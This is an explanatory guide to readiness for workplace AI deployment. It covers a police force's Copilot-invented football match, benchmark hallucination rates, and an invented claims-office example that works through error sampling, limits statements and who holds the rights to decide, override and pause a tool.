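# Preparing people before an AI tool goes live: decision rights, points for human judgement and channels for concerns

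## What readiness means beyond access

An organisation is ready for an artificial intelligence (AI) tool when the people who will use it, approve its output and answer for its results know what it gets wrong, who may make which decisions, where a person must exercise judgement, which procedure to follow, and how to raise a concern that somebody will act on. This preparation takes longer than giving staff access, which an organisation can do in an afternoon by buying licences and opening accounts. Laws, government memoranda and professional standards now require or recommend much of it, both for office assistants that draft text and for software that helps to diagnose patients.

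### An invented football match

A well-documented failure of readiness occurred at West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham in England. In autumn 2025 the force was planning for a match on 6 November between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October a Safety Advisory Group, a panel that the city council convenes and that includes the police, decided that no away fans should attend. After public criticism, the group's chair asked the force to set out in writing the information behind its risk assessment. In its report to the group on 24 October, the force stated that Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent match in the United Kingdom was against West Ham United in November 2023, but no such match took place. The inspectorate of constabulary, which examines how well police forces work, investigated at the Home Secretary's request. Its head, Sir Andy Cooke (2026),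 reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that one interviewee traced the statement to a search with Microsoft Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The interviewee called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a fluent but false statement from a language model.

The invented match reached the group eight days after the ban, so it cannot have caused the original decision, though press coverage often conflated the two. It helped to justify a decision the group had already taken and was now reconsidering. Other Copilot material arrived earlier. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes a letter of 10 October in which a police commander made questionable claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi Tel Aviv had played Ajax a year before. Some of those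 claims came from an AI search. Cooke found that the force's spoken briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's errors, but he thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they settled on their recommendation.

Parliament then heard twice that no AI was involved. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, attributed the West Ham match to "social media scraping". On 6 January he told the same MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct himself. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the Committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out.

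Guildford retired that month. His acting successor, Scott Green, stopped the force's use of Copilot "until further notice" and promised bespoke training, The JC, a Jewish newspaper, reported. Green expected the force to use the tool again, but only once it had "broader policy and guidelines in place", according to *Copilot banged up after AI hallucinates football violence*. The *Joint Audit Committee (JAC) Public Minutes* (2026) from West Midlands PCC, the office of the elected commissioner who oversees the force, show that at the end of March the chair of the force's ethics panel was still asking to be involved in planning the return of AI tools.

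National training on Copilot came in August 2026, ten months after the match appeared in the report. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* announced an online course for officers and staff in England and Wales, built on the motto "Use. Check. Own." Users remain accountable for whatever Copilot generates and should check its source, sense and impact before relying on it. The course takes about ten minutes, which is long enough to convey that output needs checking but probably too short to teach an intelligence researcher which statements to doubt. In the same month, police forces were told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements, as Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reported.

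The software was only partly to blame. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026) gives the inspectorate's definition of this bias as a tendency to read new information as confirming what one already believes. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October and traced only the invented match to Copilot. The Committee also attributed some of the Amsterdam claims to Copilot but did not say which. At least one error appears to be entirely human. The report said 5,000 Dutch officers were on duty in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 to the British force as the figure for a match in Paris. An officer had also thrown away the handwritten notes of that conversation. Much of this would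 have happened even if Copilot had been perfectly accurate, and the false statements it did supply fitted a view that the commanders already held.

### What the force lacked, and what it may have lacked

Five things might have kept a non-existent match out of the report: knowledge of the tool's limits, clear decision rights, a procedure, training, and a route for concerns. The evidence that the force lacked them is stronger for some of these than for others.

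Neither Cooke nor the Committee reported what the people who used Copilot knew about its tendency to generate false facts. They may have had no warning or ignored one.

A decision right is the recognised authority to take, approve, override or stop a decision or action. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was "unauthorised", which implies that somebody needed permission and did not have it. It is not public whether that person knew the limits of their authority.

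The failure of procedure is the best established of the five. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure whose work included validating this kind of material. Cooke found that some of the information in the report had never passed through that structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the document.

The force appears to have already had a policy on Copilot when Green suspended the tool until a broader one was ready. According to the minutes of an ethics panel on 17 September 2025, which The JC obtained, an assistant chief constable said the force had written a policy on access to Copilot and its permissible uses. But the force was still analysing what training it needed, a month before the report, and the same officer warned that training everyone would be very expensive. This does not prove that the member of staff who ran the search had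 no training.

The Committee's account shows that someone in the force knew about the AI search, but that the chief constable did not know when he spoke to Parliament. It does not show whether staff had a proper channel for raising concerns and did not use it, or had no such channel. The IOPC, which investigates police conduct, announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing afterwards to keep it out of briefings. If the allegation proves true, anyone designing a channel for concerns will want to know why the person best placed to raise the problem didn't do so.

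The members of the Safety Advisory Group relied on AI-generated statements with no means of knowing it, so preparation has to include people who receive AI output as well as those who use the tool. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate's final report recommends that members of such groups declare any use of AI and always treat AI-generated material as needing human verification.

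### The people and the terms

In an invented example, a claims office uses an AI tool to handle 2,000 insurance claims a week. The tool drafts a small payout or a refusal for each claim, and staff approve or change the drafts.

| Drafts each week | Number | Share wrongly drafted | Wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small payouts | 1,400 | 1% | 14 |
| Refusals | 600 | 4% | 24 |
| All claims | 2,000 | 1.9% | 38 |

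Telling staff that the tool is right 98% of the time would be accurate but would prepare them badly, because refusals are less than a third of the work and contain nearly two thirds of the errors. Each wrong refusal that goes uncorrected leaves a claimant without money they are owed.

The office is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the tool to use. The company that built or sold it is the *provider*. A *user* is any member of staff who works with the tool or acts on its output, including a colleague who receives a draft by email and never logs in. Some users are reviewers, who approve, correct or reject drafts before anything reaches a claimant. They need time and authority as well as knowledge. Managers answer for the results, sometimes to outsiders, as Guildford had to. Support staff keep the tool running, answer questions about it and switch it off when ordered to. An *affected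 person* is someone the office makes a decision about with the tool's help, in this case the claimant. Affected persons need no training, but they need to know how to get a human to look at their case again.

What psychologists call *automation bias* takes two forms. In the first, a person follows automated output despite contrary evidence, as when a reviewer approves a tool's refusal of a claim even though a receipt in the file shows that the claim is valid. In the second, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a tool drafts a payout and nobody notices that a document is missing. The West Ham match resembles the first form, since any list of fixtures would have contradicted it. Neither the inspectorate nor the Committee made that diagnosis, though, and automation bias is easy to confuse with confirmation bias from outside. Confirmation bias depends on what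 a person already believes and automation bias on a machine having supplied the statement, so both can contribute to the same mistake.

*Over-reliance* means accepting the tool's output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. In the claims office, a reviewer over-relies on the tool by approving one of the 24 wrong refusals and under-relies on it by overturning one of the 576 correct ones. Neither term implies a particular cause. Over-reliance can result from automation bias or from a queue that allows 40 seconds per claim. Warnings alone may reduce one error while increasing the other, so a deployer needs to count both.

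The remaining vocabulary concerns the arrangements around the tool.

- A *limits statement* is a short document that sets out for users what the tool is for, how often and where it errs, and what they must not use it for.
- A *human-judgement point* is a step at which the work may not continue until a named role has judged the matter.
- The *catch rate* is the share of the tool's wrong outputs that reviewers notice and correct. If reviewers in the claims office corrected 19 of the 38 wrong drafts, it would be 50%.
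- A *seeded error* is a known wrong output that the deployer puts into the review queue to measure the catch rate, and removes before it can take effect.
- A *fallback procedure* is the way staff do the work when the tool is unavailable or a manager has paused it.
- A *concern* is any report that the tool, or the way people use it, may be wrong, unsafe or unfair, whether or not harm has occurred.
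- An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as sending messages or changing records, as well as producing text.

### Four instruments and whom they bind

The European Union's AI Act is the only general law among the main instruments. It has been in force since August 2024 and binds providers and deployers, including some outside the EU if people use the system's output there. Its most demanding duties, including human oversight by competent staff, apply to "high-risk" systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

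In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 binds federal agencies and nobody else. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises the agencies, issued it in April 2025. It concerns "high-impact" AI, roughly any system whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. For such systems agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

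1. test the system before deployment;
2. complete an impact assessment;
3. monitor performance and adverse effects;
4. train the operators and assess them;
5. provide human oversight and accountability;
6. offer remedies or appeals to affected people;
7. consult users and the public.

Agencies had a year to comply, until April 2026. Memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, added terms for buying large language models and left M-25-21 in force. The office can withdraw these memoranda without Congress, and M-25-21 replaced one that was barely a year old, so an agency should check that M-25-21 is still in force before each launch.

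ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, staff competence and internal audits through which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. The standard is voluntary and binds only organisations that seek certification or accept it in a contract. A certificate is evidence that the management system meets the requirements, but not that a particular tool drafts refusals correctly.

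*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025, is guidance for US hospitals from the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems and technology companies. Its seven elements include governance, quality monitoring, staff education, and confidential reporting of safety events that involve AI. The guidance created no new accreditation requirement and has no compliance date, but it carries weight because hospitals already deal with the Joint Commission's inspectors.

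None of the four would have required West Midlands Police to prepare anyone, and the claims office may have nearly as little obligation to do so. The AI Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but does not mention claims handling. The office would still be accountable to its claimants and its insurance regulator if its reviewers let through 24 wrongly drafted refusals a week.

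## Establishing and writing down what the tool cannot do

The tool's provider could not have given the claims office its two error rates, 1% for payouts and 4% for refusals, because they depend on the claims the office receives, the policies it sells and the documents its claimants send in. Somebody in the office has to measure them. The work has four steps: collecting the provider's documents, asking the people who do the job what they need from the tool, testing it on local cases, and putting the results on one page. The first two steps take little effort and mainly show what to test.

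### The provider's documents

The provider of a drafting tool often builds it on another company's language model, so there may be two sets of documents to collect. The model's developer usually publishes a *system card*, a long account of the tests it ran on the model and the risks it found. The provider writes the *instructions for use*, which describe the product's purpose, the inputs it accepts and its known failures. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state accuracy and foreseeable risks in these instructions, but claims handling is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the claims office has to ask for the same information in its contract.

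A system card is good evidence of a model's general weaknesses, but it does not show how the model behaves once the provider has added its own prompts and connected it to a claims database. The instructions for use are more relevant, but any accuracy figure in them comes from other customers' files or from a test set the provider chose. The office should ask how many cases the provider tested and of what kind, which errors other customers have reported, which model and version the product runs on, and whether the provider can change the model without notice. Without answers to the last two questions, the office cannot know when its own test results no longer apply.

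A provider's headline number also depends on choices that readers cannot see. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that within about three hours this figure had changed to 2%, and the figure for an older model had fallen from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. That may well be right, but a deployer who had copied the first figure into a training slide would have had a rate about twice the revised one by the end of the day. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, put the same model's hallucination rate at 51%. The gap is so wide partly because the firm asks difficult questions and leaves correct answers out of the calculation.

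### How a language model's errors differ

Older claims software applies rules that a programmer wrote. It often fails visibly, with an error message or an empty field. It also fails the same way every time, so one correction fixes every instance of the fault. Staff who have worked with such software for years expect errors to be easy to recognize.

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and a wrong draft reads as well as a correct one. The invented football match reached the Safety Advisory Group as a statement of fact. The office's tool may likewise write that a claimant sent no proof of purchase, sounding equally confident whether or not the receipt is in the file. It may also cite a policy clause that exists but does not support the refusal.

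The same claim can also produce different drafts on different days, because most models choose among likely words partly at random. Evaluators allow for this by asking more than once. Artificial Analysis repeats many of its tests three to five times per question, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On one data analysis test, a model gets credit for a task only if all five attempts succeed. A model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt, independently of the others, would get credit for only about 59% of tasks (0.9⁵).

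Finally, a model that lacks a fact may supply a plausible one instead of admitting the gap. Artificial Analysis measures this habit with a test of 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and business, which models answer without tools such as web search. Another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as follows:

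guessing rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The formula excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, which may be a small share of all the questions.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% and 55% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the highest effort setting, which lets a model do the most work before it answers.

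The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. For some models, this score makes it possible to work out the results across all 3,000 questions. In the table, the split for Claude Opus 5.5 and the guessing rate for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, are approximate figures calculated this way.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Guessing rate |
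|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Of the four models, Claude Fable 5.2 gave the most correct answers and had the highest guessing rate. It gave fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5 but more than twice as many as Gemini 4 Carbon, which left over a third of the questions without a full answer. The right choice for a deployer depends on how much harm a wrong statement would do compared with a blank. Models have also improved a great deal since Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, when the best model scored only slightly above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on a version that leaves out questions that had become too easy, but it still guesses more than half the time when it lacks the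 answer.

A low guessing rate does not guarantee a good tool. One of the three lowest rates belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and any model can get a low rate by declining to answer whenever it is unsure. The rate also varies with the settings. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses 4% of the time at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so knowing which model a product uses is not enough to know how often it will guess.

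These figures give the office a reason to find out what its claims tool does when a file is incomplete. They do not predict how often the tool will draft a wrong refusal, because the test measures how well models recall facts from memory, while the claims tool reads a file that usually contains the answer.

### Asking the people who do the work

Reviewers know things that no provider could put in a document. They may know that many refusals turn on a single missing receipt, that claimants often send a photograph of it a week later, or that the wording of one policy changed in the spring. Whoever prepares the limits statement should sit with several of them, with real claims on the table, and ask:

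- Which claims take longest, and why?
- Which mistakes do the most harm, and who suffers it?
- What would a draft have to show before you could agree with it?
- What do you do when a document is missing or two documents conflict?

The answers become test cases. For example, if reviewers need to see which document a refusal is based on, a draft that does not name the document fails, even when the decision is right. Interviews do not measure how often the tool goes wrong. People also tend to describe the official procedure when asked how they work, so it helps to watch them handle a dozen claims.

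*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,524 incident reports and attributed as many as 83% of workplace incidents to a mismatch between what workers needed and what the system was like. The method does not show that these mismatches caused the incidents, so the figure does not establish that asking staff is the most valuable thing a deployer could do.

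The 1,524 are reports, and several reports can concern one incident. The researchers started with 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mostly on news stories, and classed 286 of them as having happened at work. They could match 214 of these to job tasks on which they had survey data, and found a mismatch in 179, which gives the 83%. Those 179 are 63% of all 286 workplace incidents, but the researchers did not examine the 72 they could not match to tasks.

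In a survey, 202 workers said which traits they would want in an AI system for tasks they knew well, given twelve pairs of opposites such as practical or imaginative, and fast or explainable. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, then read the news coverage of each incident and answered two questions for each trait: did the system show the opposite of what workers preferred, and would the incident still have happened if it had not? A "yes" followed by a "no" counted as a mismatch that caused the incident.

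The study counted a whole incident if it found one such trait in one task. The average incident involved more than two tasks, so with twelve pairs of traits there were about 27 opportunities to find a mismatch in each incident. The most common mismatch was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one, which appeared in 59% of the mismatched tasks. Hardly anyone would ask for a less precise tool, so this category probably includes many cases where the system was simply wrong. Similarly, the study classed legal tools that invented court cases as too "imaginative" for lawyers who wanted something practical, which is fair but adds little to the fact that the cases did not exist.

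The study also covers only incidents, with no comparison group, so it cannot show how often the same mismatches occur in workplaces where nothing goes wrong. If four fifths of all workplace AI is too basic for the people who use it, finding the same proportion among incidents would not be evidence that the mismatch causes them. Two researchers checked GPT-5's judgements on 100 incidents and largely agreed with them, but this shows only that the judgements were a sensible reading of the news coverage, and journalists may not have known why a system failed. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot definitively establish causation and that the database favours newsworthy, US-focused harms.

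The study's second headline figure, that developers may be responsible for 74% of the mismatched tasks, is even weaker. It is based on the preferences of 197 surveyed developers, who had not necessarily built any of the systems involved.

The collected cases are still useful. In one, a South African legal team used a tool supposedly trained on South African precedents, and it produced non-existent case law for an urgent court filing. In another, Amazon's system for managing delivery drivers ended contracts largely on punctuality data and penalised drivers for traffic and weather. Personnel staff in the survey wanted an explainable system for that kind of work, and a deployer that had asked its own staff would probably have heard the same. The study does not establish how many incidents such conversations would prevent.

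### Testing on local cases

To test the tool locally, the office runs past claims through it in a copy of the system that cannot send anything to claimants. Two experienced assessors then decide each claim without seeing the tool's draft, and a third settles any disagreement. The office compares the tool's drafts with these new decisions rather than the ones on file, because some of those may be wrong. At ten minutes a claim, 400 refusals would take the two assessors a combined total of about 133 hours, so the choice of claims matters.

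A single average would waste much of that effort, because the overall error rate of 1.9% hides the 4% rate for refusals and can change when the tool does not. Suppose a bad winter brought in more doubtful claims, and the tool drafted 1,000 payouts and 1,000 refusals in a week. There would be 10 wrong payouts and 40 wrong refusals. The overall rate would rise to 2.5% although the tool was as accurate as before on both kinds of decision, and a manager who watched only the average would look for a fault in the software.

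The office should therefore sample payouts and refusals separately. A random sample of 400 from all claims would contain only about 120 refusals. If 5 of those were wrong, the true error rate for refusals could plausibly be between 1.8% and 9.4%. Refusals make up 30% of drafts, so the tool would refuse about 400 of 1,330 past claims. The office can run that many through the tool, which costs little, and have the assessors check the refusals.

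Suppose they find 16 errors in 400 refusals. The observed rate is 4%, but another 400 refusals would give a slightly different number. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty: if the office repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Wilson's method works well for small percentages. With *p* the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96, the interval is:

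(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.04 and *n* = 400 this gives 4.4% plus or minus 2.0 points, or about 2.5% to 6.4%. In a week with 600 refusals, that is between 15 and 38 wrong ones. An office that had decided to accept no more than 5% could not yet tell whether the tool met its limit. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many cases. With 64 errors in 1,600 refusals, the interval would run from 3.1% to 5.1%, which still includes 5%.

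The same caution applies to a test that finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Finding no errors in 300 cases is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1%, or 6 wrong refusals a week. Finding none in the 30 cases that a busy team might try before launch is compatible with a rate of nearly 10%.

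The assessors should also record what the wrong drafts have in common. Suppose 40 of the 400 refusals rested on handwritten or photographed documents, and 8 of those were wrong, compared with 8 of the other 360. The error rates are then 20% and 2.2%, so the overall rate of 4% is another misleading average. The 20% is rough because it comes from only 40 cases (the interval runs from about 10% to 35%), and a pattern noticed after looking at the errors may be a coincidence. Checking a fresh batch of such claims would settle whether the pattern is real, but reviewers should know about it in the meantime.

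Two smaller tests address the peculiarities of language models. In one, the office runs 50 claims five times each and counts how many switch between payout and refusal. In the other, it removes a necessary document from each of 50 complete files and checks whether the tool reports the gap or drafts a decision anyway. If the tool drafts a decision in, say, 9 of the 50, the office has found a failure that an average over ordinary claims would not have revealed.

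Even a careful local test covers only the kinds of claim the office has already received. It also measures the tool alone, so it does not show how many wrong refusals will get past the reviewers and reach claimants.

### The limits statement

The results go into a limits statement that a reviewer can read in two minutes and keep beside the screen. The example below, for the claims office, uses invented test results that match the figures above, along with invented results from a similar test of 400 payouts.

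| Claims drafting tool | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, tested November 2026. If your screen shows another version, do not rely on this page. Tell the claims quality manager. |
| Use it for | First drafts of small payouts and refusals. A reviewer approves or changes every draft. |
| Refusals | About 4 in 100 are wrong, or 24 a week. We found 16 errors in 400; the true rate is probably between 2.5% and 6.4%. |
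| Payouts | About 1 in 100 is wrong, or 14 a week. We found 4 errors in 400; the true rate is probably between 0.4% and 2.5%. |
| Where it errs most | Refusals that depend on handwritten or photographed documents: 8 of 40 were wrong. It often reports a receipt as missing when the receipt is in the file. Open the file and look. |
| Incomplete files | When we removed a necessary document, the tool still drafted a decision in 9 of 50 claims. Check that the file is complete. |
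| What an error looks like | Just like a correct draft. Running the claim again may change the answer, but a second draft that agrees with the first does not prove it right. |
| Do not use it for | Injury claims, suspected fraud, complaints, or questions about what a policy covers. We have not tested these. |
| If something looks wrong | Correct the draft and report it to the claims quality manager, even if you caught it in time. |

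Every row either changes what a reviewer does or helps them judge how far to trust the numbers. The table gives case counts because a figure of 4% is more reliable when it comes from 400 cases than from 25.

Many statements of a tool's limits are too general to be useful. "AI can make mistakes, so check important information" is true of every AI product and gives a reviewer no reason to check a refusal more carefully than a payout. Writers can check for this problem quickly by covering the tool's name and asking whether the page would suit a different tool equally well.

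The document can also become too long, which tends to happen gradually. The legal department adds a disclaimer, the provider asks for a paragraph on intended use, and staff add another warning after each incident, until the note about handwritten receipts is on page six, where a reviewer with 40 seconds per claim will not find it. The sampling method, the full results and the provider's documents belong in a separate file for managers and auditors.

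The statement can also go out of date. In November 2026 Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), and a provider that follows such releases could change the model behind the claims tool several times in a quarter. A newer model is usually better overall but can be worse at a particular task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher overall than the model it replaced, GPT-6.1 Sol, but 14 points lower on one of Artificial Analysis' coding tests because it more often left out key facts. If an update caused the claims tool to omit facts from refusal letters, the office's November figures would no longer apply. The version number therefore comes first on the page, and the office needs a rule for retesting after an update. The claims can change too. If the insurer starts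 to cover electric bicycles, the tool may have to handle claims for battery fires, which nobody has tested it on.

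## Deciding who may decide, override and stop

A reviewer who has read the limits statement knows that the tool often reports a receipt as missing when it is in the file. That helps the claimant only if the reviewer is allowed to reject the draft. If the error keeps happening, somebody must also be able to stop the tool. Many organisations address both needs by promising to keep "a human in the loop", without specifying who that human is or what they may do.

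### Seven rights and their holders

Someone must hold each of seven decision rights: to use the tool, accept its output, override that output, pause the tool, change its settings, accept the remaining risk, and answer for the result.

People often confuse the power to override a single decision with the power to pause the tool. Suppose a tool drafts about 120 refusals each working day, and a software update raises its error rate from 4% to 20%. Wrong refusals would rise from about 24 a week to 24 a day. Reviewers who may override can correct the ones they notice, one at a time, while the tool keeps producing more. Someone has to be able to switch off the drafting the same day, before anyone has found the cause.

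Accepting a draft also sounds like accepting the remaining risk, but a reviewer who accepts a draft judges only one claim. Whoever accepts the remaining risk decides that the office can tolerate the wrong payouts and refusals that its reviewers will miss every week. That decision covers the whole operation, so a reviewer should not make it by default.

| Right | Role | Deputy | What the holder may do |
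|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tool | Reviewer | Another trained reviewer | Run it on the kinds of claim that the limits statement allows |
| Accept a draft | Reviewer | Another trained reviewer | Approve the payout or refusal after examining the claim |
| Override a draft | Reviewer | Another trained reviewer | Change or reject it without asking permission |
| Pause the tool | Claims quality manager | Team leader on shift | Stop all drafting at once and start the fallback procedure |
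| Change its settings | Claims systems manager | Senior systems analyst | Change instructions, data connections or model version, then order new tests |
| Accept the remaining risk | Head of claims | Operations director | Sign before launch, after a change of settings and before a restart |
| Answer for the result | Head of claims | Operations director | Explain decisions to claimants, the regulator and the board, and put wrong ones right |

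Each row names one role because a committee is hard to reach at short notice. Deputies matter because the person in that role may also be unavailable. If only the quality manager could pause the tool and went on leave for a week, the faulty update would produce 120 wrong refusals before anyone with authority looked at it.

The table makes pausing the tool easier than restarting it. A team leader can pause it alone, but only the head of claims or the operations director can approve a restart, because a needless pause slows the office for an afternoon while a late one costs claimants money. The systems manager may change the settings but cannot declare the change safe. The head of claims both accepts the remaining risk and answers for it, so nobody can accept a risk that someone else will have to answer for.

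The right in the last row is equally a duty, and whoever holds it needs a way to find out what happened. The chief constable of West Midlands Police answered to Parliament for an AI search that nobody had told him about.

### Authority on paper and in practice

The table settles only *formal authority*, the right to decide. In a 1997 article, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished this from *real authority*, which is effective control over decisions (summarised in Espinal Maya, 2026, *From Automation to Augmentation*). In their model, a manager has the right to choose a project but sometimes knows too little to tell a good one from a bad one. The manager then follows the recommendation of a better-informed subordinate, who in effect decides. This happens more often when managers are overloaded or decisions are urgent.

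The claims tool takes the subordinate's place whenever a reviewer approves a draft without forming a view of the claim. If reviewers examine a share *E* of the drafts well enough to form a view, the tool in effect decides the other 1 − *E*. Working hours set an upper limit on *E*:

*E* ≤ hours available ÷ (number of drafts × hours needed per draft)

Reviewing 2,000 drafts a week at 40 seconds each takes about 22 hours. If a proper check takes ten minutes, reviewers could properly check only 133 claims in that time. *E* is then at most 7%, and the tool in effect decides at least 93% of claims, although the table assigns every claim to a reviewer. Many payouts need less than ten minutes, but properly checking the 600 refusals alone would take 100 hours.

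The comparison with Aghion and Tirole is imperfect. In their model, the subordinate knows more than the manager and has different interests. The tool has no interests, and a reviewer who opens the file can often see more than the tool's output shows. Errors that nobody had time to find are therefore a greater risk to the claims office than a conflict of interest.

When such an error comes to light, outsiders see only the reviewer's formal authority, because the claimant's file shows the reviewer's name and the time of approval but not that the reviewer had only 40 seconds. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system's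 reputation. A reviewer who is held responsible but lacks the time, information or power to refuse is in this position.

### How the tool's place in the decision changes what workers need

Lee, Lee and Mutlu call a similar mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry" in *From Tool to Agent* (2026). They interviewed 16 US workers who had used an AI system at work for at least three months: six doctors, five bank employees, and five people who worked in scheduling, recruitment, marketing or supply chains. The workers' needs depended on whether the system assisted them, made the decision for them or directed their work.

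The doctors made the final decision and were accountable for it, so they wanted help checking the software. One radiologist wanted it to flag when scan quality, such as slice thickness, made a result less reliable. Experienced doctors preferred a brief signal and trainees needed fuller reasons, but the systems gave everyone the same information.

At the banks, the software approved or denied loans and the staff had to tell the customer. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker said. When two friends with very similar applications got different answers, a loan officer could offer little more than an apology. These workers wanted reasons that a customer could act on and a way to record circumstances the software had missed, such as a bankruptcy that followed a natural disaster.

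In the third group, people could in theory depart from the system's output, but they had to justify their choice only if they did. A recruiting director said that once a recommendation had appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A restaurant worker could not find out why the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar. An explanation of one shift would not have answered this. Workers needed to see patterns over time and to have someone they could raise them with.

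The same claims tool could assist one employee, direct another and decide for a third. It assists a reviewer who has time to read the file. It directs a reviewer who must write a paragraph to reject a draft but can approve one with a click. It has already decided by the time a colleague has to explain a refusal to an angry claimant on the telephone. That colleague needs the reason for the refusal in plain words and the right to send the claim back to a reviewer. A plan that considered only the people who log in to the tool would leave out both.

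The interviews show that these positions exist, but not how common they are. Each position also corresponded to one line of work in the sample, so Lee and colleagues could not separate the effects of position and occupation. For example, bank staff might need explanations to give customers regardless of who makes the lending decision.

### Checking for real authority before launch

Lee and colleagues recommend that, before deployment, organisations ask where the AI fits in the decision, who will be accountable for its output, and what those people will therefore need. The claims office can turn these questions into tests.

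The calculation of hours comes first because it costs nothing and can show at once that the plan will not work. Next, someone should watch a reviewer reject a draft in the test copy of the system and count the steps. If approval takes one click but rejection takes a written reason and a team leader's signature, the office has made it hard for reviewers to use their right to refuse. Targets can have the same effect, because a reviewer whose bonus depends on claims closed per hour loses money by taking the time to open the file.

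A short trial can reveal problems with human review that the plan does not show. With an error rate of 4%, the chance that 100 refusals contain no errors is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%, so reviewers who approve all 100 have almost certainly let at least one error through. They may have missed the errors or not felt free to object, so the office has to ask them which it was, preferably without their manager present.

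The organisation needs to test the right to pause with a drill. On an ordinary afternoon when the quality manager is away, the team leader on shift is told to stop the tool, and someone times how long it takes. This is an easy way to find out whether the team leader lacks a password, or whether only the provider's support desk can switch off the drafting.

The office should also ask several people separately who is allowed to pause the tool, and compare their answers with the table. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) proposes a more elaborate comparison of documented and practised authority, using decision logs, maps of who influences whom, and structured interviews, but has not yet tested it. Research on the subject is thin. Espinal Maya found direct evidence on how organisations divide decision authority between people and AI in only 14 of 120 papers, so the tests above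 are based more on common sense than on established method.

Reviewers given more power may overturn some of the 576 correct refusals, and in a chain of connected tasks one person's override can disrupt everyone else's work. A supply chain analyst told Lee and colleagues that coworkers who ignored the system's output broke "everything for everyone else". These risks are a good reason to record overrides and review them later, but not to make each one difficult.

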